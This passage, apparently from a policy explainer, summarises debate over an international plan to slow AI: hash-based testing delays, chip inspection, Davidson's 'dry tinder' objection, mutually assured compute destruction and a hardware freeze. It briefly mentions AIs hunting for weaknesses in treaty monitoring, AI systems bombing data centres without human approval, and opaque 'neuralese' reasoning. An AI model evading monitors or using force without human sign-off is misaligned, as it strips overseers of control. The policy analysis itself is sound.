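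A waiting period needs a different kind of evidence, because a company could claim that a new model was an old one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that companies send an auditor a hash of each version of a model. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, so changing the weights would change the code. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash, and the company could use that version only for safety tests until the period ended.

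The proposal would let the company continue training the model while it waited. Forbidding this would give the company a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate for the next training run. The auditor could also allow early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already loose and the new version could help stop it.

An agreement between countries is harder to verify than rules on companies. A company would have trouble tampering with its data centres without an employee noticing, but a government could order its engineers to do it, or interfere with the chips before anyone installed them. The AI Futures Project therefore wants inspectors to use hardware such as taps on the network cables between chips, which could help to show that a data centre was only running finished models, not training new ones. If countries signed an agreement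 before this equipment was ready, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time. Inspectors would also have to find any chips that a country hadn't declared.

### What happens to the compute if the deal breaks

Plan A would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion but let the supply of compute keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson objects that the extra compute would make an explosion much faster if the agreement failed. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

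Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an explosion about five times faster. After n tenfold increases,

speed of the explosion = 5^n × its original speed.

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Suppose that an explosion in 2030 would have lasted a year:

| When the agreement fails | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
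|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600 | Less than a day |

The last row extrapolates a long way, since the limits that Ord and Trammell describe would probably take effect well before an explosion could be as short as a day. But even an explosion that took two weeks would leave people almost no time to react. Lifland estimates a 35 to 40% chance that an agreement would fail or weaken badly within five years, by which time compute would have grown more than a hundredfold.

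Unused software would build up too. Companies would publish their discoveries, and governments would ban the ones that looked too dangerous, so a country that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each might be tempted to go first, fearing that a rival would secretly reach superintelligence within a week.

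How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But suppose a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%. Plan A would then supply the missing compute, and if the agreement broke down, the plan could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

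### Destroying data centres

Davidson had raised this problem with the AI Futures Project when commenting on a draft. In August the project acknowledged that excess compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved, and said this was why it proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Under this arrangement, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would work only while they received encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend on American messages. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

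Davidson sees three difficulties. One is detecting a violation in time. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new model and algorithms to somewhere safe. The country could also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that people would need some AIs to look for the same weaknesses to fix them.

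The data centres must also be easy to destroy, in case a country secretly disables the shutdown mechanism in its chips. Davidson would ban each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres, to keep it from flying in troops to defend them. The arrangement gets more complicated if a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States couldn't stop Europe without China's help, and China might be working with Europe.

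Davidson worries most that a country wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back, but here fear of retaliation would protect the cheater. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could leave them alone and join the race.

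Destruction would also leave China further behind. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Both countries also keep some older chips in storage, out of each other's reach. If they destroyed all their other chips, China would be left with only a tenth as much compute as the United States. To prevent quick rebuilding, each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president would have to order this because of a danger that many voters might no longer believe in.

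Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide, without human approval, to bomb the data centres of any country that broke the agreement. This would make the threat more credible, but it depends on AIs that people can trust with weapons. In Plan A, people don't give AIs the final say over nuclear launches until around 2040, but by 2033 there would already be enough compute for an intelligence explosion lasting two weeks.

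### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson proposes instead that countries stop building data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, they would have little more compute than when they signed it. Someone who worked on publishing *AI 2040* had made a similar suggestion.

The main argument for growing compute is that it is probably a safer way to make AI more capable. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language. With few chips, they would have reason to use smaller, more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback of limiting compute, but replies that developers will have to learn to align such models eventually, and that less capable AI whose reasoning people can still read could help.

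Software is also easier to steal than data centres, so a secret project could benefit from every advance. Davidson thinks developers could reduce this problem by improving security and choosing algorithms that work only with a lot of compute. They could also design software to run well only on the special chips in approved data centres.

He isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with software because the choice is easier to reverse. If models with unreadable reasoning proved too hard to align, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If they had started with hardware and couldn't verify the agreement, they would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories.

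This argument leaves out Plan A's reason for preferring compute, which is that nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. Davidson's approach is therefore better only if developers can keep most discoveries secret or make them useless without enormous data centres.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in both compute and algorithms, and so strengthen its position if a race resumed. He fears that China might then dominate the world under a single dictator. But he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship, and he supports its basic aim of slowing AI down.
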